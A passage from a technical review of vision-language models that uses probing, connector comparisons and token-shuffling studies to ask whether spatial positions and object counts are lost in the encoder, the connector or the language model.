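Each extra spoon moves the average one more step in the same direction, so a linear probe only has to measure how far it has moved. For the same reason, the probe could be measuring how much of the picture the spoons cover, and one large spoon might give the same result as two small ones. A score of 95% is therefore good evidence that the encoder's output varies with the number of objects, but weaker evidence that it keeps them separate. The task also includes no more than four objects, and the newer models that Jia and colleagues tested were almost always right in that range.

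### Circles, lines and coloured grids

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) found a much wider gap on simple drawings. In one task, the model must say whether two filled circles of equal size overlap or touch. In another, it must say whether two bent lines cross zero, one or two times. The team studied the two smallest open models they had tested, Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion parameters, with a CLIP encoder) and LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters, with a SigLIP encoder). Both encoders learned by matching images to text. The team trained linear probes on the averaged patch vectors from 8,880 circle drawings and 4,410 line drawings, then tested the probes on about 1,000 new drawings of each type.

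| Model | Task | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Line crossings | 99.47 | 99.58 | 33.14 |
| Phi-3.5 | Two circles | 99.82 | 99.73 | 73.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Line crossings | 100 | 100 | 37.78 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Two circles | 100 | 100 | 83.63 |

Guessing scores 33% on the lines and 50% on the circles, so Phi-3.5 extracted no useful information about the crossings, even though they could be identified almost perfectly from its encoder's output. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models receive the information but fail to decode it.

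A circle probe trained only on close calls, with a gap or overlap of 5% of the diameter, was perfect on circles with a gap or overlap of 25%. A probe trained only on wide gaps and large overlaps did poorly on the close calls. The encoder's output therefore contained the answer for close calls, but in a form that a probe trained on easy cases would miss. A language model that has mostly seen well-separated objects may miss it for the same reason.

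Comparing models of different sizes also gives evidence that doesn't depend on probes. The largest LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion parameters, has the same SigLIP encoder as the smallest but did much better at reading a circled letter and at counting shapes with more space between them. The small model was therefore probably failing to use information that its encoder supplied.

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gradually increases the detail in an image to see when the encoder and the full model each fail. A model sees a square grid of coloured cells and a key that assigns a number to each colour, and it must write out the grid as rows of numbers. The image stays at 512 by 512 pixels, so the cells shrink as the grid gains rows and columns. With three colours, guessing gets about a third of the cells right. Among commercial models, GPT-5-mini didn't transcribe any 9 × 9 grid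 without error, and Gemini-3-Pro transcribed every 12 × 12 grid perfectly but only 47.3% of the 20 × 20 grids.

For the open models, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder's vectors before the step that merges neighbouring patches. Both encoders turn the image into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch vectors. The probe's procedure is:

1. Arrange the vectors in their original 32 × 32 layout.
2. Stretch or shrink that layout to the size of the coloured grid by blending neighbouring vectors, so that every cell gets one vector.
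3. Apply the same small network, with one hidden layer, to each cell's vector to predict its colour.

The team used 8,000 grids for training, which at 32 × 32 cells is more than eight million labelled cells. The table gives the percentage of correct cells in three-colour grids. The team tested the written answers on small grids and the probes on large ones.

| Grid | Method | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
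|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | Written answer | 97.9 | 69.6 |
| 9 × 9 | Written answer | 65.1 | 40.0 |
| 12 × 12 | Written answer | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| 20 × 20 | Encoder probe | 100 | 99.9 |
| 32 × 32 | Encoder probe | 100 | 100 |
| 48 × 48 | Encoder probe | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| 64 × 64 | Encoder probe | 69.3 | 54.8 |

By 12 × 12, both models' accuracy was close to chance, while the probes made no errors on grids with seven times as many cells, so the encoder can't be the reason for the drop in accuracy. The connector could still be the cause, because the probe used 1,024 patch vectors and the language model receives only 256 merged tokens. But each cell in a 12 × 12 grid is about 43 pixels wide and a merged Qwen token is 32 pixels wide, so merging alone probably doesn't blur the cells together.

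The probe's task is also easier than the model's because the researchers arranged the vectors for it. The probe didn't have to identify which vector belonged to row 7, column 3, or track its position while writing 144 numbers. The models seem to have had trouble with these steps. In both open models, accuracy fell as the transcription moved right and down through the grid, apart from a partial recovery in the last rows.

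The number of colours also affected the probes and the answers in opposite ways. With ten colours instead of three, the Qwen probe's accuracy on 48 × 48 grids fell from 72.3% to 54.4%, but the accuracy of Qwen's written answers on 6 × 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when few colours appear, many tokens look alike and the model loses track of its position. If poor encoding had caused the errors, more colours should have made the written answers worse too.

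The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has the same type of encoder as the 8-billion one but got 62.4% of cells right on 12 × 12 grids. The small Qwen models have a different encoder that scored higher under the probe (81.6% on 48 × 48 grids), but their transcriptions were worse.

The encoders do lose detail on the densest grids, but some of the errors there could come from the probe. In a 64 × 64 grid, four cells share one patch. The probe applies the same small network to all four and can distinguish them only by how the neighbouring vectors blend.

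### Left, right, above, below

Chandhok and colleagues got the reverse result when they asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Random guessing would again score 25%.

| Model | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 7B | 50.4 | 50.0 | 27.7 | 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
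| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

They conclude that the CLIP encoder loses the arrangement and that LLaVA-1.5's language model makes up for some of the loss. They attribute this to the training data. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern spatial arrangement, whereas the captions used to train CLIP-style encoders rarely mention it. The share fell to about 26% for LLaVA-NeXT, which they suggest could explain its lower score.

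The training data may well explain why LLaVA-1.5 answers better than LLaVA-NeXT, but it doesn't follow that the encoder loses the information. By the data processing inequality, LLaVA-1.5's language model can't recover image information that the encoder's patch vectors lack. It also couldn't have reached 74% by guessing from the wording, because Vicuna, the language model LLaVA-1.5 is based on, got 25.6% on these questions without the image. The patch vectors must therefore hold enough information to answer at least 74% of the questions, and the probe's 50.5% reflects the probe's own limits.

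The probe may have scored near 50% because it didn't receive the question. It could detect that a dog and a cat are side by side, but not which animal's position to report, so it would have to guess between "left" and "right". If the questions name each object first equally often, even a perfect probe would score 50%. Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probes, including those for CLIP and two similar models, all scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. The only connector probe that clearly beat 50% was for InstructBLIP, whose connector receives the question along with the image. This explanation is a guess, since the team doesn't report which answers the probes confused.

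Averaging is a separate obstacle. Imagine an encoder that gives patch i the vector

hᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ

where cᵢ describes what the patch shows and pᵢ describes exactly where it is. The average over the image is then

(1/576) Σ cᵢ + (1/576) Σ pᵢ

The position term is the same for every image, because every image has the same 576 positions. The content term is the same whether the mug is on the left or the right, because it adds up the same patches in a different order. A probe on the average could not distinguish the two photographs, even though every vector contained its exact position. Real encoders mix content and position in more complicated ways, so some information about arrangement can survive averaging.

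*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* directly tests how much averaging matters. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images, with the object of interest 5 to 50 metres from the camera. The images within each set differ in only one respect. One set shows a truck ahead with either its left or right blinker on, and another shows a pedestrian walking on the left or right side of the road. The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of six small models, including versions of Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

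They built the probes' inputs in two ways. In one, they averaged all the patch vectors. In the other, which they call region-pooling, they cut the image into a left and a right part, averaged each part separately and joined the two averages into one vector. They report accuracy corrected for chance,

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the probe's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100%. On a question with two options, a corrected score of 85% means that the probe gets 92.5% right.

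With full averaging, probes for the truck's blinker scored close to 0 throughout the vision encoder. Changing only the pooling, to region-pooling, raised their scores at 5 metres to about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. Probes for the pedestrian's side of the road already scored up to 76% in Ovis2.5 with full averaging, and close to 100% at short distances with region-pooling.

The researchers' cut gives the region-pooled probe information about which side each vector came from. Its score shows that the patch vectors and their order together determine the answer, but the individual vectors may contain little information about where they came from. The language model has the order too. In all six models, the score for the blinker jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two of the language model's middle layers, even when the researchers fully averaged the visual tokens. That measurement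 also included the state of the last token, where the language model can combine information from both sides of the image.

### Encoded and misreported

The driving researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *perceptual failure*, a linear probe can't read the fact from the model's last layer, and the model answers badly. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe can read the fact but the model still gives the wrong answer. For a fair comparison, they trained new probes on the answer position alone. InternVL3.5 had a clear cognitive failure on the truck's blinker at 5 metres, where the probe was nearly perfect but the model's answers were close to chance. Ovis2.5 had fewer such failures than the other models. Cognitive failures were especially common for counting traffic barrels, judging which way a bicycle was moving and, except in Ovis2.5, identifying the blinker.

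The researchers define perceptual failure by the last layer of the whole model, so despite its name, the category includes facts that the encoder captured but the language model failed to carry forward. One example is the direction a pedestrian or bicycle is facing. At 5 and 10 metres, region-pooled probes read it well from Ovis2.5's encoder, but the fully averaged probes in the language model did poorly, even with the last token included. The researchers name the language model as the main bottleneck for direction at short range, so a better vision encoder, which they suggest might fix perceptual failures, wouldn't help there.

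At long range, the encoder more plausibly loses the information. Neither kind of probe could read much about the blinker from the encoder at 20 metres or beyond, and the language model didn't recover the answer either. Detecting whether a pedestrian was present was nearly perfect up to 20 metres and got worse from 30 metres onward.

Averaging over patches probably makes the loss of distant pedestrians look worse than it is. A pedestrian 30 metres away measures about 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image. With patches 16 pixels wide, that is about 18 of roughly 8,000 patches, or about 0.2% of the average. In Ovis2.5, the corrected score for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the language model's first and last layers. All the image information in those layers had come through the encoder, so the encoder must have kept more than the average showed.

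### Why the verdicts on spatial arrangement conflict

The studies use "spatial" for different things. Whether two circles touch depends on a small area of the drawing, and the patches there look different when a gap is present. That difference can survive averaging, wherever on the canvas the circles are. Reading the colour of a grid cell is also local, and Zhang and colleagues supply the location in their test. To tell whether a dog is left of a cat, a reader has to connect each animal to its place and know which animal the question is about. Near-perfect scores on circles and grids therefore don't contradict a score of 50% on left, right, above and below.

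The encoders also differ in their training. LLaVA-1.5 uses a frozen copy of CLIP, while the developers of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 continued to train their encoders as part of the full model. Zhang and colleagues compared encoders before and after that training. On 32 × 32 grids, the probe got 75.4% of cells right from the original encoder behind Qwen3-VL-8B and 100% from the version in the finished model. For InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy on 48 × 48 grids rose from 70.9% to 98.8%. Qwen's developers also changed how the encoder represents position, so its improvement may not come from training alone. Either way, a study of frozen CLIP is a poor guide to what information a Qwen encoder passes on. Models with similar training also differ from one another. For example, Ovis2.5's encoder did consistently better than the others on the driving images.

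A probe's training images limit what it can show. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of drawings made by the same program that made the test drawings, which gave the probes practice that the language models may never have had. The driving researchers set a stricter test, training their probes on 400 images per class at each distance and testing them on scenes from a different simulated town. They also tried the probes on real street photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for whether a pedestrian was present and 62% to 90% for how many there were, although the counting test had only 52 photographs. They had no real photographs to test blinkers or sides of the road. PaintSkills, the circle drawings and the coloured grids are all computer-generated too, so these studies don't show how well a probe could read left and right from an encoder's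 output for a photograph of a real, cluttered table.

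## What does the connector lose?

The coloured-grid probes in the last section read 1,024 patch vectors, but the connector passed only 256 tokens to the language models. The connector can lose a fact that the encoder records well, either because its output is too small to hold the fact or because training never rewarded keeping it.

### When size forces a loss

LLaVA's connector outputs more numbers than it receives, so any loss there comes from its weights, not its size. If its first weight matrix nearly cancels the direction the encoder uses to record a patch's horizontal position, that position won't reach the language model.

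A merging connector has to fit four patches into one token. Suppose that each patch supplies a single number, 1 if it shows part of a spoon and 0 if it doesn't, and that the merged token is also a single number. Averaging the four patches gives 0.25 whether the spoon is in the top-left patch or the bottom-right one, so the token shows how many patches contain spoon but not which ones. Now let the connector compute

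t = a + 2b + 4c + 8d

where a, b, c and d are the four patch numbers. Each of the 16 possible patterns gives a different t from 0 to 15, so one number holds everything that four did. But if the patch numbers can take any value, the trick fails. With a = 2 and the rest 0, t is 2, and with b = 1 and the rest 0, t is also 2. No other choice of weights would avoid such collisions.

Real mergers have the same problem on a larger scale. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder's vectors have 1,280 numbers in every version of the model, while the merged token's width depends on the language model.

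| Version | Numbers in (4 patches) | Numbers out (1 token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5,120 | 2,048 | 0.4 |
| 7B | 5,120 | 3,584 | 0.7 |
| 72B | 5,120 | 8,192 | 1.6 |

If the 7B merger were a single matrix, it would send at least 5,120 − 3,584 = 1,536 independent directions to zero, and two squares of a photograph that differed only along those directions would get identical tokens. This loss is unavoidable if the encoder's vectors vary in all 5,120 directions, but if the vectors for real photographs vary in only 3,000, a well-trained merger could keep everything. The dimensions of the 72B version's merger don't force any loss.

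Recording which of the four patches in a merged square contains the tip of a spoon takes only two bits. Even if the merger dropped this information, the error would be at most one patch in each direction, too small to reverse the left-right order of the mug in column 7 and the bowl in column 18. Counts of small objects that share a merged square are more easily lost.

The way a merger combines its patches may matter as much as the size of its output. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression*, argue that ordinary pooling lets repeated content drown out distinctive content. If three patches show tabletop and one shows spoon, the spoon contributes 25% of the average. Their alternative treats the patches as data points in a small regression and uses the fitted coefficients as the token. In its simplest form, this is

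h = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹v

where the rows of K are the patch vectors scaled to length one, v holds one learned score per patch, and λ limits the size of the coefficients. With three identical tabletop vectors, a spoon vector at right angles to them, equal scores of 1 and λ = 1, the tabletop's total weight is 3/4 and the spoon's is 1/2. The spoon's share rises to 40%.

Models with this compressor matched those with the standard merger while using 55.6% fewer visual tokens, which is the saving from merging 3 × 3 patches instead of 2 × 2. So at least some of what the standard merger loses at higher compression could be kept with the same number of tokens. Yang and colleagues' explanation fits plain averaging better than it fits the standard merger, which is a small nonlinear network and could in principle learn to favour a distinctive patch.

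### Learned queries

Resamplers compress much more. In *BLIP-2* (2023), the resampler, called the Q-Former, outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers in total. A typical encoder output of 257 vectors with 1,024 numbers each has 263,168, more than ten times as many. The Q-Former can't keep everything in a detailed image, but its output is large enough to record the position of one mug, which takes only a few numbers.

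The bigger risk comes from how a query reads the patches. In its basic form, the output for query q is

z_q = Σᵢ a_qi · W hᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector for patch i, W is a learned matrix, and the weights a_qi are positive and add up to 1. Each weight depends on the query and on the content of hᵢ. Nothing in the formula depends on where patch i sits in the grid, so if someone shuffled the patch vectors, the output would be exactly the same. Position gets through only if the encoder has written it into the vectors themselves and the queries learn to copy it. *Flamingo* (2022) reports that adding explicit codes for grid position brought no improvement. Its developers suggest that their convolutional encoder already included position in its vectors.

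Text in documents is a hard test because a reader has to keep hundreds of small shapes in order. *NVLM* (2024) fine-tuned a Flamingo model on 30,000 document images to check whether it could at least memorise them. The training loss stayed around 0.4 after many passes through the data with the resampler, but fell to 0 without it. The paper suggests that the resampler may shuffle spatial information in a way that later layers can't undo. The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from the resampler's limited capacity.

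Comparisons of whole models lead to the same conclusion. *Honeybee* (2023) averages normalised scores on six spatial tasks, such as locating objects and judging relations. With 256 visual tokens each, a model with a resampler averaged 45.6 and one with a simple linear connector averaged 52.6, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. Honeybee's own connector, the C-Abstractor, mixes neighbouring patches before compressing them and reached 56.3. *DeCo* (2024) reports 40.9 for a Q-Former, 54.4 for a C-Abstractor, 56.0 for averaging neighbouring patches and 56.4 for a linear connector that doesn't compress. Averaging therefore scored only 0.4 points lower than not compressing. This is some evidence that merging patches does little harm, although benchmark questions rarely depend on where something lies within a small square.

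### A frozen resampler and a retrained one

Whole-model scores can't show whether positions are missing from the resampler's output or only hard for the language model to use. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, an earlier work than the similarly titled benchmark by Deng and colleagues, tested this by probing the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They used three tasks:

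- In RefCOCOg, the probe predicts the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes.
- In VSR, it judges whether a caption about the relation between two objects is true.
- In Region Cell Matching, which they created, it judges whether a described object is in a named cell of a 3 × 3 grid, such as "top left".

Guessing scores 50% on the second and third. The Q-Former receives the text along with the image, so its output can already reflect which object the phrase is about. The team also concatenated the 32 query vectors instead of averaging them, and trained a single linear layer on the result. They ran each test once with the Q-Former frozen and once training it together with the probe.

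| Resampler | Task | Frozen | Trained with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | RefCOCOg | 30.26 | 71.72 |
| BLIP-2 | VSR | 64.97 | 80.50 |
| BLIP-2 | Region Cell Matching | 69.49 | 81.35 |
| InstructBLIP | RefCOCOg | 19.92 | 69.34 |
| InstructBLIP | VSR | 55.72 | 76.99 |
| InstructBLIP | Region Cell Matching | 63.08 | 80.86 |

ViLT, a model of similar size that keeps its patch vectors, scored 68.93 on RefCOCOg after fine-tuning, so the retrained Q-Formers caught up with a model that doesn't compress. Thirty-two queries are enough to hold the object positions these tasks require. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the released Q-Formers lack these positions, or hold them in a form that is hard to read, because nothing in their original training required them. They recommend training objectives that refer to objects.

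The joint result is also evidence about the encoder, which wasn't probed directly. The retrained Q-Former got its image information only from the encoder's vectors, so by the data processing inequality those vectors must contain enough information about position to support the higher scores. The rise from 30 with the Q-Former frozen to 72 with joint training therefore indicates that much of the loss occurs at the connector. The low frozen score alone could have reflected loss in the encoder instead.

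A weak probe doesn't seem to explain the low frozen scores. When the team replaced the linear layer with a four-layer network, BLIP-2's frozen score on RefCOCOg rose only from 30.26 to 34.49. Vectors from the Q-Former's intermediate layers did no better than its final output. The complete InstructBLIP model got 61% on VSR and 51% on Region Cell Matching, so its language model wasn't recovering the positions in some way the probes missed.

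Both frozen Q-Formers preserved position best for object categories that fill large areas of the image and worse for those far from the centre, as if they were summarising the main subject. In our photograph, that would favour the mug over a spoon near the edge.

### Neighbours before and after

Li and colleagues measured the connector's effect without training it or choosing a task. For each image x, they found the k most similar images according to the encoder's output, then the k most similar according to the connector's output, and computed the overlap:

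R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

R is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that are the same before and after the connector. If two of three neighbours are the same, R is 0.67. R was averaged over images from three question-answering datasets, with k set to 10, 50 and 100.

About half the nearest neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2. LLaVA's highest overlap was 61.6%, at k = 100. Li and colleagues' headline figure of 40 to 60% divergence describes these two models, but Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbours.

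Qwen's connector changed the images' nearest neighbours most, but it was also the only one of the three that improved search in a test on bird photographs. Li and colleagues used the same vectors to search for other photographs of the same species. The share of searches with a match in the first five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen improved because its developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model.

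A connector can completely change an image's nearest neighbours without losing any information. Suppose each image is represented by two numbers, with a query at (0, 0), image A at (1, 0) and image B at (0, 2). A is nearer to the query. If the connector multiplies the first number by 10, A moves to (10, 0) and B becomes nearer. The neighbour overlap at k = 1 is then 0, but dividing the first number by 10 recovers the original values, and a linear probe would score the same before and after the connector.

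The measure can also miss a real loss of position. For their main results, Li and colleagues averaged each image's vectors into one before comparing images, so a connector that output the correct tokens in random order would leave the neighbours unchanged. When they compared the full sequences instead, in a check on vectors of LLaVA's size, the overlap at k = 10 was 0.49 rather than 0.55. Full sequences reflect the layout, but the distance between two of them depends on everything in the picture, and one mug's column is a small part of that. The neighbour results are therefore poor evidence of whether the connector loses or keeps positions or counts.

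### Rebuilding the encoder's vectors

Li and colleagues' second method works patch by patch. They trained a network f to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, and measured the error at each patch:

L(x, i, j) = ‖ψ(x)ᵢⱼ − f(C(ψ(x)))ᵢⱼ‖²

Here ψ(x)ᵢⱼ is the encoder's vector for the patch in row i and column j, and C is the connector. A high error means that f couldn't recover what the encoder had recorded for that patch. They trained f on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and compared the error with the quality of each model's captions, measured by CIDEr, a score for agreement with captions written by people.

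| Model | Average error | Caption score, quarter with highest error | Caption score, quarter with lowest error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.087 | 73.98 | 86.96 | −0.077 |
| Idefics2 | 0.796 | 40.84 | 66.13 | −0.214 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.069 | 12.45 | 13.56 | 0.001 |

The correlations are too weak to support Li and colleagues' claim that areas of high loss reliably predict where models struggle. A rank correlation of −0.214 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in caption ranks, and one of −0.077 for less than 1%. Cluttered photographs may also be harder to both reconstruct and describe, which would produce a correlation even if the connector did no harm.

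Their test on questions is better designed. It used photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, with the region containing the answer marked. LLaVA gave more wrong answers when error was higher in the answer's patches, and fewer when it was higher elsewhere, so general clutter can't explain the pattern. In one case, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a picture, an 8, and answered "18". Patches covering the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Idefics2 gave more wrong answers when error was higher anywhere in the image. For Qwen2.5-VL, there was no clear relationship.

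Qwen's error probably reflects a failed reconstruction. Li and colleagues rescaled the vectors using the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so a network that always produced the average vector would have an error of about 1 per number. Qwen's error was 1.069 on all five image collections they tested. If the reported errors are averages per number, as one of their tables suggests, f learned almost nothing about individual images.

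The type of reconstruction network also affects the error. For LLaVA, replacing a three-layer network with a transformer raised the error on the blind photographers' pictures from 0.050 to 0.237. The reconstructors for Idefics2 and Qwen were both transformers, so we can't use the table to rank the three connectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate loss in the connector from limits in the reconstruction network.

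Even a perfect reconstructor would weight every feature equally. The numbers that encode a mug's column might be a tiny part of each vector, so a connector could destroy them while barely raising the average error.

### Probes that find little or no drop

Jing and colleagues used linear probes to test how much usable information is lost across LLaVA's connector. Probe accuracy fell by only about a point on ImageNet, from 96.27% to 96.15% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small image, and from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. None of the three image collections tests positions or counts.

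Jing and colleagues also found that the connector's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the language model's vectors for a matching caption, where 1 means the same direction. They suggest that the connector preserves visual features but aligns them badly with words. The low similarity isn't evidence of a fault by itself, because the language model's layers can learn to use vectors very different from word vectors, but poor alignment could make positions hard to use.

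The best evidence on counts comes from the probes in the last section. Scores on Chandhok and colleagues' counting probes changed by at most 1.3 points across the connector, and scores on Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' probes for circles and line crossings changed by about 0.1. Two of Chandhok and colleagues' models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, use the type of resampler that did so badly on positions, yet counts of one to four objects could still be read from the connector's output. A connector can evidently keep a small count while losing the objects' positions. Chandhok and colleagues' probes for left, right, above and below don't show whether the connector loses that information, because they already scored only about 50% on the encoder's output, which left little to lose.

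The driving study is the clearest exception. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* reports that when probes counted zero to four pedestrians or barrels in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, their scores dropped slightly at the connector, then recovered inside the language model. Ovis2.5's chance-corrected score for pedestrians 10 metres away rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16. In these two models the connector is the only route for image information, so the recovered part of the count must have passed through it in a form that the linear probe couldn't read. This reasoning doesn't apply to Qwen3-VL, whose extra connectors bring in vectors from earlier encoder layers.

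InternVL3.5 also lost much of the information about which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, and the researchers call its connector a strong bottleneck for this. They didn't see the effect in their other models, including Qwen models that also merge four patches into one, so merging alone doesn't explain the loss. The cause is probably something specific to InternVL3.5. Its connector has 12.6 million parameters, the fewest of any they tested.

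### Connectors that researchers have barely tested

Most of the evidence about positions in resamplers comes from the Q-Former. Li and colleagues' neighbour and reconstruction results for Idefics2 don't address positions directly. For merging connectors, the main test of spatial facts before and after the connector is the driving study, which used simulated images. None of these probes compared counts above four before and after a connector, although models make most of their counting errors on larger numbers.

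Gemma 3's connector combines far more patches into each token than Qwen's does. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3's connector averages each 4 × 4 block of the 4,096 patch vectors and projects the result, leaving 256 tokens that each cover a square 56 pixels wide. Several dots or spoons could fit in one such square. The models in *DeCo* did well with averaging, but spatial benchmark scores don't measure whether the count of objects within a block is lost.

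Ovis2.5's connector converts each visual feature into probabilities over a learned table of visual "words", then outputs the weighted average of their vectors. The driving study found only a small drop in counts at this connector. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* explains that Granite, an open family of models, compresses a 24 × 24 grid to 12 × 12 several times with different weights and adds the results at different depths of the language model. A probe on only one of these sets of tokens would miss the information in the others.

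Swapping in a different connector also doesn't clearly show what the original one loses. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (Che, Quan et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 65.46% of one set of real photographs with its original connector, but in only 36.95% with a C-Abstractor. On a second set, accuracy fell from 89.82% to 29.53%. Yet *Honeybee* found the C-Abstractor better than an uncompressed connector on spatial tasks. Qwen3-VL's language model had learned to read its original connector's tokens, so the drop may come more from unfamiliar tokens than from lost count information.

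## Do positions in the language model come from the image features or from token order?

LLaVA's language model receives 576 visual tokens and could get the location of an object, such as a mug, from two sources: location information that the vision encoder may have written into the mug's token, and the position number that the language model assigns to that token. The two sources agree in an ordinary photograph, so asking where the mug is can't show which one the model used.

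Researchers disagree. Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that the language model reconstructs positions itself and doesn't rely on position information from the encoder. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* argues that the encoder is the main source of positions and the language model is a backup. The first view suggests fixing how language models number visual tokens, and the second suggests fixing the encoder.

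### How a model marks position

The image encoders in CLIP, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 add a learned vector to each patch before the first layer. The vector depends only on the patch's position in the grid, so the patch in row 12, column 7 gets the same vector whatever it shows.

Most language models, and the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, use a *rotary* code. To decide how much one token draws from another, an attention layer computes a query vector q from the first token and a key vector k from the second, and takes their dot product. A rotary code splits the numbers in q and k into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with the query at position m and the key at position n, the dot product becomes

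|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two before the turn and θ is the turn per position. Only the distance between the tokens matters. The code adds nothing to the tokens' vectors, so a token's place in the line can enter its vector only through attention.

LLaVA's language model numbers its tokens along a single line. To get from a token's place n in the image part of that line to its column, it would need something equivalent to

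column = ((n − 1) mod 24) + 1

The mug's token is the 271st, and 270 divided by 24 leaves a remainder of 6, so the token is in column 7. The input doesn't include the row length of 24 tokens, so the model has to infer it. Qwen2.5-VL's language model gives each visual token separate numbers for its row and column.

### Row and column, layer by layer

Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured how well each layer preserves location information in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL3.5-8B. They trained linear classifiers to predict each token's row and column at every layer of the encoder and the language model, and at the connector's output. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

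The classifiers did well in the early encoder layers and mostly failed by the last ones. Accuracy was still low at the start of the language model, then rose quickly, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5. At LLaVA's connector output, the signal was strong only for tokens at the four corners of the image. Inside the language model, tokens at the breaks between rows were also easier to locate than the others. The team suggests that the model uses corners and row breaks as anchors to infer the grid.

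*Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in LLaVA's encoder, using a linear probe that predicted a token's exact position. The probe's accuracy was 98.37% at layer 1, 61.92% at layer 12, 7.30% at layer 17 and 2.61% at the last layer probed. The paper concludes that the language model must rely heavily on its own position numbers.

The probe doesn't fully support that conclusion. Guessing among the 576 possible positions scores 0.17%, and naming an adjacent cell counts as a complete miss. A probe that always found the right 6 × 6 block of cells and guessed within it would score 1/36, or 2.8%, close to the 2.61% that Chien and colleagues measured at the end of the encoder. Yet it would place the mug in columns 7 to 12 and the bowl in columns 13 to 18, so it would always put the mug to the left of the bowl. The score alone doesn't show whether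 a probe's errors fall near the right cell or all over the image.

The rise inside the language model may come from token order, which attention can write into the tokens' vectors. The peak shows that the language model builds a map of the grid, but not whether it uses the map when it answers.

### Shuffling the line

If the language model gets positions from token order, shuffling the tokens should ruin its answers about position. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens just before the language model, so that each vector kept the encoder's information but moved to a random place in the sequence. They asked the models either for the coordinates of a box around a named object or for a list of the objects present. The box score is the percentage of predicted boxes that overlap the true box by enough to pass a threshold, averaged over three thresholds.

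| Model | Task | Normal | Object's tokens shuffled | All tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Box | 35.3 | 35.3 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | Box | 47.0 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Box | 72.6 | 37.7 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | Naming | 58.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | Naming | 65.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Naming | 83.3 | 83.2 | 81.2 |

After all the image tokens were shuffled, the models could still name objects but could hardly locate them, so the layout in the encoder's features isn't enough for these three models to produce a box. Shuffling only the tokens inside the object did not worsen LLaVA-7B's boxes, so that model seems to need the object's tokens to fill the right region but not to be in the right order within it. When the team copied random tokens from the object into a ring around it, the predicted boxes grew to match. They describe the damage from shuffling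 inside the object as slight, which is true of LLaVA, but InternVL3.5 lost almost half its score.

Chien and colleagues came across the same dependence through *pruning*, which discards less important visual tokens to save computation. When they removed just 1% of the tokens in MiniGPTv2, another open model, accuracy at locating described objects fell from 87.35% to 18.58%, while accuracy on general questions about images barely changed. Losing three of 256 tokens can't explain such a large drop. The pruning method ranks tokens by importance and passes them on in that order, so nearly every surviving token gets a new position number. In LLaVA, reassigning the numbers without removing any tokens also lowered accuracy. Pruning cut LLaVA's accuracy at locating objects from 56.14% to 15.34%, and giving the surviving tokens their original numbers raised it to 51.42%.

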